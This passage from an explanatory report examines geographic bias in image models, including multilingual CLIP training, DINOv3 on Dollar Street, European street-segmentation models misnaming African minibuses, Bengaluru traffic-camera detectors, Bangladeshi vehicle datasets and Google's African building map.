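An earlier English version set the threshold at 170,000 captions per concept, so a concept with 1.7 million captions would keep a tenth of them and one with 5,000 would keep them all. In a language with few web pages, the same threshold would remove almost nothing, and common concepts would crowd out rare ones. Chuang and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each language, so that rare concepts supplied about 6% of matches in every language.

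The largest model trained by Chuang and colleagues scored 81.3% on ImageNet, compared with 80.5% for its English-only counterpart. A smaller model still lost accuracy in English when they added the other languages. The large model also processed more image-caption pairs, in proportion to the data added, so the improvement required more computing as well as more languages. But the result shows that the loss on ImageNet in *No Filter* is avoidable, which removes a major reason for discarding non-English captions. Chuang and colleagues also argue that the wider coverage improves recognition of things specific to a region, but this can't be tested on ImageNet.

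### Learning from pictures without captions

A model that learns from pictures alone doesn't need its training images filtered by language. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, learns this way, using two copies of a network. The first copy receives small or partly hidden views of a picture and is trained to match the output of the second, which receives larger views. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first's.

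Training on unlabeled images produces features but no class names, so researchers have to add the names when they test a model. *DINOv3* (2025) follows the protocol of *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022). *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) describes such a test, in which the researchers fine-tuned each model on part of the larger ImageNet collection and measured top-5 accuracy on Dollar Street. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from the ImageNet pictures used in fine-tuning.

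The table compares DINOv3 with DINOv2 and SEERv2, an older model that also learned without labels. The last two columns compare the groups' odds of a correct answer.

| Model | Low income | High income | Africa | Europe | Low-income odds as a share of high-income odds | African odds as a share of European odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 85.6% | 23% | 33% |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 89.7% | 22% | 33% |
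| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 90.7% | 23% | 34% |

From SEERv2 to DINOv3, the income gap fell from 26.9 points to 21.3 and the regional gap from 19.7 to 14.0. The odds barely moved relative to each other. The newer models are better everywhere, and the gap in points has narrowed mainly because accuracy in rich homes is approaching its ceiling. (*DINOv2* (2023) puts its own model's shortfall at 25.7% for Africa and 31.7% for poor homes, more than the scores in this table imply.)

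These percentages look much better than SigLIP's, but SigLIP's were top-1 scores and these are probably top-5, with a more generous matching of names.

Replacing ImageNet pretraining improved accuracy more on images from poor homes than on those from rich ones. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair* reports that SEER had relative accuracy gains of 23% in low-income homes and 21% in Africa over a network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. The gains were smallest in high-income homes, Europe and the Americas.

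### From image models to assistants

Many multimodal assistants, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, combine a CLIP-type image model with a language model. A better image model does not necessarily make a better assistant. Wang and colleagues connected their mid-sized image models to a language model and fine-tuned the combination on about 40 tasks, including describing pictures and reading documents. Average scores with the image models trained on 1 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs differed by at most 0.3 points.

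One of those tasks, MaRVL, is close to a regional test because native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose its concepts and pictures. The system has to judge whether a statement about two pictures is true. Accuracy stayed between 76.2% and 77.0% whichever collection the image model was trained on. These figures are averages over the five languages, so they do not show whether the system did worse in some places than others.

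None of these results measures how accurately the commercial assistants of 2026 identify soap or stoves, and scores for image models are a poor substitute. An assistant can answer "a bar of soap on a stone" instead of choosing from a list, and its user can mention being in Nepal. These differences could remove many of the errors that come from Dollar Street's labels, but not those in which the model mistakes an object for food.

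The 2019 test by DeVries and colleagues would work well for AI assistants, because human judges can accept answers in any wording. A repeat would need local judges, and new photographs in case an assistant has trained on Dollar Street's pictures and labels.

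## Vehicles: European street models on six continents

Most household photographs in these tests show one main object, which the model only has to name. A street scene can contain dozens of objects, so a street model has to find each one as well as name it. It can find an object correctly and still misname it, for example by drawing an accurate outline around a minibus but labelling it a car.

Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2025) measured the two kinds of error separately in *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*. They took models trained on street scenes from in and around Germany and tested them on photographs from six continents.

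### Training in Germany, testing worldwide

The training pictures came from Cityscapes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They drove a camera through 50 cities, mostly in Germany, from spring to autumn, avoiding heavy rain and snow. Annotators traced the objects in 5,000 of the pictures, 2,975 of them for training.

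The test pictures came from Mapillary Vistas, a dataset that Neuhold, Ollmann and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Mapillary Vistas Dataset for Semantic Understanding of Street Scenes*. They chose its pictures from photographs that volunteers had taken with phones, action cameras and other devices. Vistas does not include locations, so Nair and colleagues looked up the coordinates through Mapillary and ended up with 10,547 usable pictures.

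Four of the six models perform instance segmentation, which means they outline each object pixel by pixel. These are Mask R-CNN, a widely used design, and three versions of the newer OneFormer, built on the Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L and ConvNeXt-XL networks. The other two models, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv7, only draw boxes around objects. The seven classes were person, rider, car, bus, truck, motorcycle and bicycle.

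Street models often start from ImageNet weights. Cordts and colleagues trained one this way in 2016. Nair and colleagues did not compare different starting weights, so their results provide little evidence about how much ImageNet contributed to the errors.

### Scores by continent

Researchers usually score such models by average precision, calculated at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This can hide a regional gap, as Nair and colleagues show with an invented example. If a model's IoU is below 0.2 for every African bus and between 0.25 and 0.45 for every Asian one, its average precision is zero on both continents. A lower threshold would reveal the difference, but choosing one would be arbitrary.

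For each real object, they therefore took the prediction of the right class that overlapped it most. An object with no such prediction scored 0.

continent score for a class = sum of the best IoUs ÷ number of objects in that class

This score doesn't penalize false detections. A model that detected ten buses on an empty road would score no lower, but a traffic count based on it would be ten buses too high.

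The table shows the scores for outlines drawn by the Swin-L model.

| Class | Europe | Africa | North America | South America | Asia | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Car | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Scores for people and cars differ by at most 0.04 between continents, compared with 0.14 for trucks and 0.26 for buses. Scores for motorcycles, bicycles and riders also vary much more than those for people and cars.

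Nair and colleagues report that the models did worst in Africa and Asia on the five classes that varied, but this is only partly true for Swin-L. Its scores for buses and trucks were clearly lowest in Africa, but it did as well on trucks in Asia as in Europe, and it did worse on buses in North America than in Asia. It also scored higher on bicycles in Africa (0.51) than in Europe (0.46).

### Minibuses and thin-wheeled motorcycles

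Swin-L often labelled African buses and trucks as cars. Minibuses are a common form of public transport in Africa, and they look like the large cars and vans on European streets.

The Cityscapes class definitions make this error likely. A van counts as a car if the cab and cargo space form a single body, while a bus is a vehicle intended to carry nine or more people in public or long-distance transport. The label depends partly on use, as it does with Dollar Street's "toilet paper", so the same vehicle could be a car when a plumber drives it in Hamburg and a bus when it carries passengers in Kampala. Training a model on more pictures of German vans would probably make it more confident that a minibus is a car.

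The model also frequently labelled African and Asian motorcycles as bicycles. Nair and colleagues attribute this to thin wheels, which make many of these motorcycles resemble European bicycles. Training on local pictures may not completely solve the problem. Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) found that a model trained on *IDD*, their collection of street pictures from India, still often confused motorcycles and bicycles.

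Fewer errors came from partly hidden objects. If only part of a bus is visible, the model may call it a car, and this happens in Europe too.

### Separating naming from finding

To measure how much naming errors contributed, Nair and colleagues merged classes that the models often confused. They grouped cars with buses and trucks, motorcycles with bicycles, and people with riders.

Suppose a model outlines a bus with an IoU of 0.6 but labels it a car. The bus scores 0, because no prediction has the right class. Class merging changes the correct label and all the model's car and bus predictions to "car-bus". The labels now match, so the outline scores 0.6, and the researchers count that score toward the bus class. If the only other bus was labeled correctly with an IoU of 0.5, the average for buses would rise from 0.25 to 0.55.

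Merging raised Swin-L's score from 0.17 to 0.52 for African buses and from 0.43 to 0.54 for European ones. The model had therefore found African buses about as well as European ones. If it outlined misnamed buses as accurately as correctly named ones, it had correctly named about a third of the African buses it found (0.17 ÷ 0.52) and about 80% of the European ones.

For trucks, by contrast, Africa's score rose from 0.33 to 0.45 and Europe's from 0.47 to 0.55, so the gap shrank only from 0.14 to 0.10. Most of Africa's disadvantage must come from missed trucks, poor outlines or wrong names outside the merged group.

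### How much of the variation comes from naming

Nair and colleagues summarised the differences between continents with the coefficient of variation (CV):

CV = standard deviation of the six continent scores ÷ their mean

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean, divided by that mean. The division makes classes with high and low scores comparable. For Swin-L's bus outlines, the standard deviation is 0.090 and the mean is 0.34, so the CV is 0.26. After merging, the standard deviation is 0.016 and the mean is 0.55, so the CV is 0.03. This 89% fall is the method's estimate of how much of the variation is due to naming.

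Across the five classes that varied most, Nair and colleagues report shares of 19% to 88% for boxes and 10% to 90% for outlines. They conclude that the geographic bias comes from naming errors and that the models find objects about equally well everywhere.

That conclusion is too strong because the ranges come from Swin-L alone, and the supplement to *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* gives mostly lower figures for the other five models. The table shows how much merging reduced the CV for boxes.

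| Model | Bus | Truck | Motorcycle | Rider | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-XL | 74% | 29% | 31% | 27% | 17% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 67% | 30% | 30% | 34% | 8% |
| YOLOv7 | 55% | 34% | 33% | 14% | less than 1% |
| Mask R-CNN | 29% | 29% | 27% | 16% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | rose by 33% | 52% | rose by 9% | 7% | 2% |

Only four of the 25 figures are reductions of more than 50%, and three of those are for buses. With Mask R-CNN, naming accounts for less than a third of the variation in every class.

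The measure also tends to overstate the share due to naming. Merging raises the average score, which lowers the CV even if the differences between continents stay the same. For Swin-L's truck outlines, the CV fell by 42%, but the standard deviation fell by only 30%.

A rise in the CV after merging does not mean that naming errors were harmless. Before merging, Faster R-CNN's boxes scored 0.36 for African buses and 0.30 for European ones. Merging raised these scores to 0.61 and 0.43, which widened the differences between continents and so raised the CV. Wrong names had lowered this model's scores more in Africa than anywhere else, which hid how well it located African buses.

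How well a model finds objects can also depend heavily on region when it has to place them in three dimensions. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested detectors that use laser scans to draw a 3D box around each car. On the easiest American cars, a detector trained in Germany had an average precision of 11.9%, compared with 85.3% for one trained on American scans. This was mainly because American cars are larger, so the German-trained detector drew boxes of the wrong size. A simple correction for average car size raised average precision by 41.4 points. Errors in naming the type of vehicle explain little of the gap, since the test covered only cars.

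### Coarser labels

Nair and colleagues advise developers who use a European model worldwide to choose broader classes, such as "four-wheeler" instead of car, bus and truck. The change needs no new pictures or training, because software can replace the model's labels with the broader ones.

Broader classes are useful when the exact name matters little. A system that only has to avoid collisions may need to detect a large vehicle ahead, but not identify whether it is licensed to carry passengers. Some of the groups are awkward even for this purpose, since motorcycles are usually much faster than bicycles, and riders faster than pedestrians.

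For a traffic count, broader labels can remove the information the city wants. The test pictures from Africa contain 80 buses and 1,090 cars. If a model found all of them and labelled every car correctly, but labelled 54 of the buses as cars, its car count would be only 5% too high, but it would count just 26 buses, about a third of the true number. A "four-wheeler" label would make the total correct but leave the city with no bus count, so it could not tell whether a road carried mostly private cars or minibuses full of passengers.

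Class merging changes only how researchers score a model's answers, so a model that mistakes minibuses for cars still does so afterwards. Nair and colleagues nevertheless wrote in the first version of their paper, in 2024, that merging had "significantly mitigated" the bias. To count minibuses, a developer would have to teach the model to recognise them, for example by fine-tuning it on regional vehicles.

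Broader labels would improve scores somewhat even without a regional gap, because choosing from fewer names is easier. Varma and colleagues trained a model on Indian pictures and tested it on others from the same collection. Its average IoU was 66.6% with 26 labels, 72.6% with 16 and 85.9% with seven. Their labels form a hierarchy, so it may be better to keep the narrow classes and report "bus" when the model is confident and "four-wheeler" when it is not. But a model trained on European streets may be confidently wrong about minibuses, so a developer would need some local pictures to check when its confidence can be trusted.

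### Few African pictures, one score for Asia

The number of test pictures differs enormously between continents:

| Continent | Pictures | Buses | Trucks | Motorcycles | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 3,752 | 943 | 886 | 1,022 | 1,691 |
| North America | 3,090 | 435 | 1,057 | 149 | 380 |
| Asia | 2,157 | 459 | 1,205 | 743 | 411 |
| South America | 712 | 350 | 275 | 388 | 160 |
| Oceania | 682 | 94 | 165 | 37 | 69 |
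| Africa | 154 | 80 | 84 | 128 | 24 |

About 1.5% of the pictures come from Africa. If scores for individual objects have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the average for 80 African buses has a margin of error of about ±0.07, far smaller than Swin-L's 0.26 gap between Europe and Africa. For the 24 African bicycles, the margin is about ±0.12, so they may have scored higher than European bicycles by chance. The true margins are probably wider, because objects in the same photograph share its lighting and camera.

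The African pictures may also miss many kinds of street. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators that also uses Mapillary photographs, under-represents informal settlements and cities with few contributors.

Vistas draws on the same volunteers' photographs, so it probably has similar gaps. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street datasets, counts 52 entries for Europe and 29 for Asia, but none for Africa or South America.

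Asia has enough pictures, but its single score covers countries with very different traffic. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about driving scenes, treats China, Japan, Singapore and India separately. Its questions on Japan are mostly about road signs, while those on India are mostly about pedestrians and overtaking. Nair and colleagues did not compare countries because some, including Uganda and Mozambique, had only one picture. They could still have reported separate scores for the Asian countries with the most pictures.

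An average for Asia could hide serious problems in India. Varma and colleagues tested a Cityscapes-trained model on Indian streets and compared it with one trained on Indian pictures. They calculated intersection over union (IoU) over all the pixels of each class, so pixels wrongly assigned to a class lowered its score.

| Training pictures → test pictures | Person | Car | Bus | Motorcycle | Bicycle |
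|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes → Cityscapes | 81% | 94% | 78% | 60% | 76% |
| Cityscapes → India | 30% | 58% | 19% | 47% | 10% |
| India → India | 73% | 89% | 78% | 80% | 42% |

Here even the scores for people and cars, which hardly varied between continents in the Vistas test, were far lower on Indian streets. The Indian-trained model did well on both, so the Indian pictures were not simply too hard. Part of the drop may come from differences in cameras and labelling, and the 2018 model was an older design than OneFormer. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a European model will find people and cars equally well everywhere.

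Researchers could now run a similar test in Bangladesh with RSUD20K. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) describes it as a collection of more than 20,000 street pictures from the country, with boxes around locally common vehicles.

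## Vehicles: fine-tuning on Bengaluru's traffic cameras

Researchers at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru labelled pictures from the city's police cameras and used them to fine-tune six detectors to recognise Indian vehicles. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset, UVH-26.

The team started from detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of web photographs. COCO has classes for cars, buses and trucks but none for autorickshaws, so these detectors either miss autorickshaws or label them as something else.

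### From police footage to labelled pictures

The work went as follows:

1. The police provided footage from about 2,800 cameras, recorded over 25 days in February 2025. The team used only daytime frames, because the cameras usually record in black and white at night.
2. Paid experts drew boxes around the vehicles in about 3,000 pictures and sorted them into 14 classes common in India. These include three-wheelers (autorickshaws), minibuses, tempo travellers (tall passenger vans), light goods vehicles and four types of car.
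3. The team fine-tuned several COCO detectors on the expert-labelled pictures. It then picked out 100,000 other frames that were crowded or on which the detectors disagreed, and had the best detector, an RT-DETR, propose boxes for them.
4. Some 565 students from across India corrected the proposals in an online contest with prizes and internships. They could move, relabel, delete or add boxes.
5. In each batch of 15 pictures, five were hidden tests that the experts had already labelled. The team had changed some of the labels in these, so a student who accepted everything would score badly.
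6. About five students checked each picture. The team averaged the positions of their boxes and gave each vehicle the label that most of them chose.

The release contains 26,646 pictures from the first week of the contest, with 316,220 labelled vehicles. The team also tried giving more weight to the votes of students who did well on the hidden tests, but detectors trained on the resulting labels were slightly less accurate.

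Students left about 83% of the boxes unchanged, relabelled about 7% and deleted another 7%. Only about 1% of the boxes were new. The software's proposals may have been good, but the students may also have trusted them too much. For *BMD-45*, a larger dataset of 45,986 pictures from the same contest, Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2026) compared the students' final labels with the experts'. About 93% of the students' boxes matched an expert's, but the students missed about a sixth of the vehicles that the experts marked. They apparently found it easier to check a proposed box than to notice a vehicle the software had missed.

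### Results on cars, buses and trucks

The team tested the detectors on 400 expert-labelled pictures not used for this fine-tuning. The scores below are for the best detector, RT-DETR-X, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Class | Trained on COCO only | Fine-tuned on UVH-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Bus | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Truck | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Mean (mAP) | 0.40 | 0.67 |

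All six detectors improved. The abstract reports gains of 8.4–31.5%, which are percentage points of mAP. In relative terms, the best detector's score rose by about two-thirds. YOLO11-X gained least, rising from 0.39 to 0.47, and DAMO-YOLO-L did not improve on cars. The team did not train any detector from random weights, so the results don't show how much the COCO pretraining helped.

Some of the improvement on trucks probably comes from learning how Indian standards classify vehicles. A COCO detector has no class for light goods vehicles and may label many of them trucks. The comparison matches COCO's "truck" only to the Indian class for heavy trucks, so those detections could count as false. Tempo travellers also have no matching COCO class, and a COCO detector might label them buses. Ignoring detections of these two classes when scoring would show how much they affect the results.

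It is also unclear how much the students' checking improved the detectors. The RT-DETR that proposed the boxes was trained on only about 2,700 expert-labelled pictures, yet it scored about 0.70 on the experts' test pictures. The best final detector, trained on about 21,000 pictures that students had checked, scored 0.57 across 13 classes.

These two scores may not be comparable. The *BMD-45* paper divides the 3,017 expert-labelled pictures into training, validation and test sets that total 4,037, so some pictures may have been in more than one set, which could have inflated the earlier score. Running the earlier detector on the same 400 test pictures would allow a fair comparison. If it did as well as the final one, a city with a small budget could pay experts to label 3,000 pictures and skip the contest.

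### Autorickshaws, minibuses and types of car

The comparison with COCO leaves out autorickshaws, which a COCO detector cannot name. It therefore understates the practical benefit for a city that wants to count them. These are some of the fine-tuned RT-DETR-X's scores on the Indian classes:

| Class | Average over ten IoU thresholds | At IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo traveller | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Three-wheeler | 0.69 | 0.93 |
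| Light goods vehicle | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Sedan | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Hatchback | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| SUV | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Bus | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Multi-utility vehicle (three rows of seats) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Minibus | 0.14 | 0.19 |

A distinctive shape seems to help more than a large number of examples. Tempo travellers are fairly rare in the training images but have the highest score, while hatchbacks are among the most common vehicles and score much lower because they look like other cars.

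Fine-tuning did not stop the detector from misidentifying minibuses, which are rare and similar to buses. When the team merged buses and minibuses for the COCO comparison, the score at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.84, higher than for either class alone. The detector therefore probably finds most minibuses but labels many of them as buses. In the tests by Nair and colleagues, European models often labelled minibuses as cars. Bengaluru could now count autorickshaws reasonably well from its cameras, but it would still need many more labelled examples to count minibuses.

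### Indian traffic or high cameras?

Sharma and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the camera angle. Police cameras point down from poles, so vehicles appear smaller and hide each other more often than in most photographs. But on images from the same cameras, the COCO detector scored 0.86 on cars and 0.31 on buses at an IoU of 0.5. A high camera alone therefore does not make the detector fail, though the angle could change how a tall bus looks more than how a car does.

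The India Driving Dataset (IDD) is useful here because its cameras were at street level, like those of the German Cityscapes collection. Varma and colleagues collected 10,004 pictures on 182 drives in and around Bengaluru and Hyderabad. Their annotators first practised on Cityscapes pictures until they matched more than 95% of the original labels, so labelling differences are less likely to explain the results.

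Here too, accuracy fell most for buses and trucks. On Indian streets, the Cityscapes-trained model trailed the Indian-trained one by about twice as much on buses as on cars, and its IoU for trucks was 30%, compared with the Indian-trained model's 79%. The Indian-trained model scored 17% on German buses, about as low as the Cityscapes-trained model's 19% on Indian ones. The same classes did poorly without a change in camera height, so Indian vehicles and streets probably explain a good part of the gap in Bengaluru as well.

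The *BMD-45* paper comes closest to testing region and camera angle separately. The table shows RT-DETR-X's scores when trained on one collection and tested on another. UA-DETRAC comes from fixed cameras above Chinese roads, and TrafficCAM from Indian street cameras. Each row uses only the classes the two collections share, so scores should be compared within a row.

| Other collection | Trained on it, tested on Bengaluru | Trained and tested on Bengaluru | Trained on Bengaluru, tested on it | Trained and tested on it |
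|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-DETRAC (China, high cameras) | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| IDD (India, street level) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| TrafficCAM (India, high cameras) | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The cross-dataset tests conflict on whether region or camera angle matters more. On Bengaluru's traffic cameras, the detector trained on Indian street-level pictures reached 56% of the local detector's score, while the one trained on Chinese high cameras reached 40%, which suggests that region matters more. But the Bengaluru detector reached 83% of the local detector's score on Chinese high cameras and only 60% on Indian street-level pictures, which suggests that camera angle matters more.

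TrafficCAM comes from the same country and type of camera as the Bengaluru data, yet detectors lost about 40% of the local score when moved between the two datasets in either direction. Other differences must therefore matter a lot, such as the number of cameras and how annotators drew and named the boxes. UA-DETRAC has 1.21 million boxes, but they show only about 8,250 different vehicles at 24 locations. The local scores in Bengaluru may be inflated, because the test labels began as proposals from another RT-DETR. Given the poor result on TrafficCAM, other Indian cities should test a Bengaluru detector on their own cameras before relying on it.

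A better experiment would use four training sets of equal size, one from high cameras and one from moving cars in both Bengaluru and a European city such as Hamburg. Each set would cover the same number of places, and the same annotators would label them all with the same class definitions. Researchers would fine-tune a separate copy of the same COCO detector on each set, then test all four copies on new high cameras in Bengaluru. Comparing the two detectors trained on high cameras would measure the effect of region, and comparing the two trained in Bengaluru would measure the effect of camera angle. Testing on high cameras in Hamburg as well would show whether Bengaluru's crowded streets are harder for detectors in general.

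As a quick first check, researchers could also run the COCO detector, without any further training, on buses filmed from poles in Hamburg. If it scored about 0.25 there too, the camera angle would be the likely cause. A score near 0.6 would suggest that Bengaluru's buses and traffic were the cause.

### Bangladeshi vehicles

Several types of vehicle in Bangladesh are missing from both COCO and UVH-26. For *Bangladeshi Native Vehicle Detection in Wild*, Saha, Islam and colleagues (2024) collected 17,326 images from 17 districts, using phones, action cameras and YouTube videos. The 81,542 bounding boxes cover 17 classes, including cycle rickshaws, natural-gas three-wheelers known as CNGs, and bhotbhotis, which are three-wheelers with a single-cylinder diesel engine.

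The best detector, YOLOv8, reached an mAP of 0.85 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 0.64 averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. At the 0.5 threshold, it scored 0.96 on bhotbhotis, 0.92 on CNGs and 0.88 on rickshaws, but only 0.67 on pedestrians. As in Bengaluru, local vehicles with a distinctive shape are not especially hard to detect once a detector has a class for them and enough examples.

Saha and colleagues did not test a COCO detector before fine-tuning, so they did not measure how much fine-tuning improved it. They also split the pictures at random, which could put frames from one video in both the training and test sets. The overlap is clearer in their test under different lighting, where the day, low-light and night groups together contain 81,502 vehicles, almost the whole dataset. Most of those test pictures must therefore also have been training pictures.

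The same doubt applies to the results for bad weather. Adding rainy and foggy pictures to the training set raised YOLOv8's mAP from 0.62 to 0.89 in rain and from 0.49 to 0.92 in fog. Both final scores are higher than the detector's overall score of 0.85, which would be surprising if the test pictures were not in the training set. The low initial scores still suggest that detectors trained only in good weather can perform poorly in rain and fog.

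Scores from different Bangladeshi collections are hard to compare. In *Finetuning YOLOv9 for Vehicle Detection*, Fahim (2024) took a detector pretrained on COCO, fine-tuned it on the Poribohon-BD collection and reached an mAP of 0.93. About a fifth of that collection is altered copies of other pictures, so some test pictures may be near-duplicates of training pictures. In *Performance Analysis of YOLO-based Architectures for Vehicle Detection from Traffic Images*, Alamgir, Shuvro and colleagues (2022) trained older detectors on 7,390 pictures, mostly from Poribohon-BD and the DhakaAI collection. Their best score on 499 DhakaAI pictures was 0.29.

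The newer detector explains little of that difference. Saha and colleagues tested the same four YOLO versions on both collections. The models scored between 0.42 and 0.46 on DhakaAI and between 0.89 and 0.98 on Poribohon-BD. A city choosing a detector should therefore test the candidates on its own pictures instead of comparing published scores.

### Adding a missing class

A developer who needs only one extra class does not have to relabel everything. *Eyes on the Road* (2026), a study of where Indian motorcyclists look, fine-tuned a COCO detector on autorickshaws. The detector found 76% of the autorickshaws, and about 93% of its detections were correct. That may be enough to study what riders look at, but a traffic count made with this detector would miss nearly a quarter of the autorickshaws.

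Some newer detectors accept written class names, so a user can add "autorickshaw" by typing it. *BMD-45* tested one of these, Grounding DINO, on about 3,000 expert-labelled pictures from Bengaluru without fine-tuning it. It scored 0.13, compared with 0.46 for the best detector trained on the India Driving Dataset. Its score is an average over all classes, so it does not show how well Grounding DINO recognised autorickshaws.

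The institute now uses a newer model of this kind, SAM 3, to label training pictures. In *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Analytics on Edge-Cloud Fabrics for City-Scale Camera Networks*, Sharma, Naman and colleagues (2026) explain that hand labelling takes too much work to repeat in every city. They give SAM 3 phrases such as "a sedan", keep the boxes it marks with at least 30% confidence, and use them to fine-tune a small detector that, unlike SAM 3, is fast enough to run on live video. But if SAM 3 mistakes minibuses for buses, the small detector will learn the same mistake.

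*TrafficFab* (Arya, Naman and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the system, sends only uncertain detections for relabelling. In the paper's example, the software accepts labels above 70% confidence and discards detections below 40% as noise. This reduces computation but could miss the errors that matter most. A minibus labelled as a bus with high confidence keeps the wrong label, and an unfamiliar vehicle detected with very low confidence never reaches SAM 3. Having people check a random sample of frames would catch both kinds of error.

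### Consent and privacy

Bengaluru's police installed the cameras for a public safety project called Safe City, and the institute reused the footage to study traffic. Unlike GeoDE's contributors, who chose which photographs to take and send, people who pass a police camera on the way to work cannot choose what is recorded or shared. Asking everyone in a month of footage for consent would be practically impossible. The *BMD-45* team had approval from an ethics board, which can weigh the risks to these people but cannot consent on their behalf.

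Before publishing the pictures, the team used software to blur faces and number plates and to remove text such as camera names and times. *BMD-45* acknowledges that no automatic method is guaranteed to remove everything that identifies a person. Neither dataset paper reports what share of faces and plates the software missed. The licence lets anyone copy and reuse the pictures, so if the team later found an unblurred face, it could not recall the copies already made.

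The team showed the students the original frames, with faces and plates visible, so that they could clearly see small vehicles and fine differences between classes. The *BMD-45* paper says that only authorised annotators had access, but these included hundreds of volunteers working through a website. They probably didn't need to see faces to label the vehicles. The best detector scored 0.57 whether or not the training pictures were blurred, although the two YOLO11 detectors lost 4 to 5 points with blurring. The team could have given some students blurred frames and checked whether their labels were any worse.

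*Unsupervised Detection of Entry and Exit Regions from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) also uses the footage, tracking vehicles through video from 25 Safe City cameras to count how many turn each way. A public release of that dataset is planned. Matching vehicles between cameras could reveal where someone goes each day, although a path across one junction reveals little about a driver. *TrafficFab*'s design avoids one privacy risk by training detectors on computers near the cameras and sending only the updated weights to a central server, so the raw video does not have to leave the area.

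## Buildings: satellite models for Africa

A satellite image shows a house as a small patch of roof, without the doors and windows visible in GeoDE's ground-level photographs. Most of ImageNet's pictures were also taken from the ground, so its weights seem an odd starting point for a model that has to find roofs. Two projects tried them in Africa, with opposite results. The weights clearly improved a Google model that outlines buildings across the continent, but they lowered accuracy in a much smaller study of informal settlements in Nigeria.

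### Labelling 99,902 satellite images

*Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google made Open Buildings, a map that began with the outlines of 516 million African buildings. The team trained its model on 99,902 satellite images, each covering 300 by 300 metres, in which annotators had marked 1.67 million buildings. It tested the model on another 1,920 images with 80,672 buildings. Random test locations would have shown mostly empty land, so the team chose 47 areas that included villages, cities, informal settlements and refugee facilities.

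Each pixel covers 50 centimetres, so a hut three metres wide is only six pixels across. The annotators followed rules for the cases that are hard to judge at that size:

| What the image shows | Rule for annotators |
|---|---|
| A round thatched roof that could be a treetop | Look for paths, clearings and shadows |
| A family compound with homes and grain stores | Mark the homes and ignore the smaller outbuildings |
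| A walled yard that could be a large building | Leave it out if the wall casts a shadow on the inside |
| Houses packed so tightly that their boundaries are invisible | Label the group as "dense buildings" |

Ignoring grain stores makes sense for a population map, but from above, a one-room home beside a larger house can look like a store. The last rule also has a drawback, because the team treated each dense group as one ordinary building during training, which may teach a model to merge neighbouring homes. Leaving these groups out of training gave about the same score.

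### From pixels to outlines

Google used a U-Net, a type of network with two halves. The first half, the encoder, condenses a picture into features. The second half, the decoder, expands them back into a full-size grid with a score for every pixel. The method works as follows:

1. Before training, software shrinks every labelled building by one pixel on each side, which leaves a gap between houses that touch.
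2. The model learns to give each pixel a confidence that it belongs to a building. Training penalises mistakes near the edges of buildings most heavily.
3. To make the map, software keeps the pixels above a chosen confidence and joins neighbouring ones into separate buildings.
4. It then expands each building by one pixel, to undo the shrinking, and traces its outline.

The penalty for a picture is roughly the sum of weight × error over all its pixels. To set the weights, software marks the edges of the labelled buildings and blurs the marks, so that the weight fades with distance from an edge. A pixel in a narrow alley is close to two edges and gets weight from both, which is useful because labelling the alley as roof would merge two houses. When the team removed one technique at a time, the score fell most without the edge weights.

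The team then improved the model through several rounds of self-training, in which each new model learned to reproduce the previous one's confidence values on unlabelled images. This raised mAP at an IoU of 0.5 by an average of 0.057. The unlabelled set began with 100 million images, over 90% of them without buildings, and the team used its best model so far to filter the set down to 8.7 million. If that model detected no buildings in an image of a village, the team probably discarded the image, so the next model could not learn from it.

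The finished model still had trouble in Timbuktu, where roofs barely stand out from the surrounding sand. In Cairo, it tended to split large buildings into several smaller ones. In test areas in Sierra Leone and Mozambique, annotators had overlooked some isolated buildings, which lowered the model's scores because correct detections counted as errors.

### What ImageNet weights added

Sirko and colleagues compared several starting points for the encoder, running each version five times. The alternatives to ImageNet came from training a model on one million African satellite images to predict either how bright a place is at night or where it is.

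| Starting weights | mAP, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.531 ± 0.003 |
| Satellite images, night brightness | 0.579 ± 0.005 |
| Satellite images, rough location | 0.582 ± 0.004 |
| Satellite images, finer location | 0.583 ± 0.004 |
| ImageNet | 0.601 ± 0.018 |
| ImageNet, then night brightness | 0.610 ± 0.006 |

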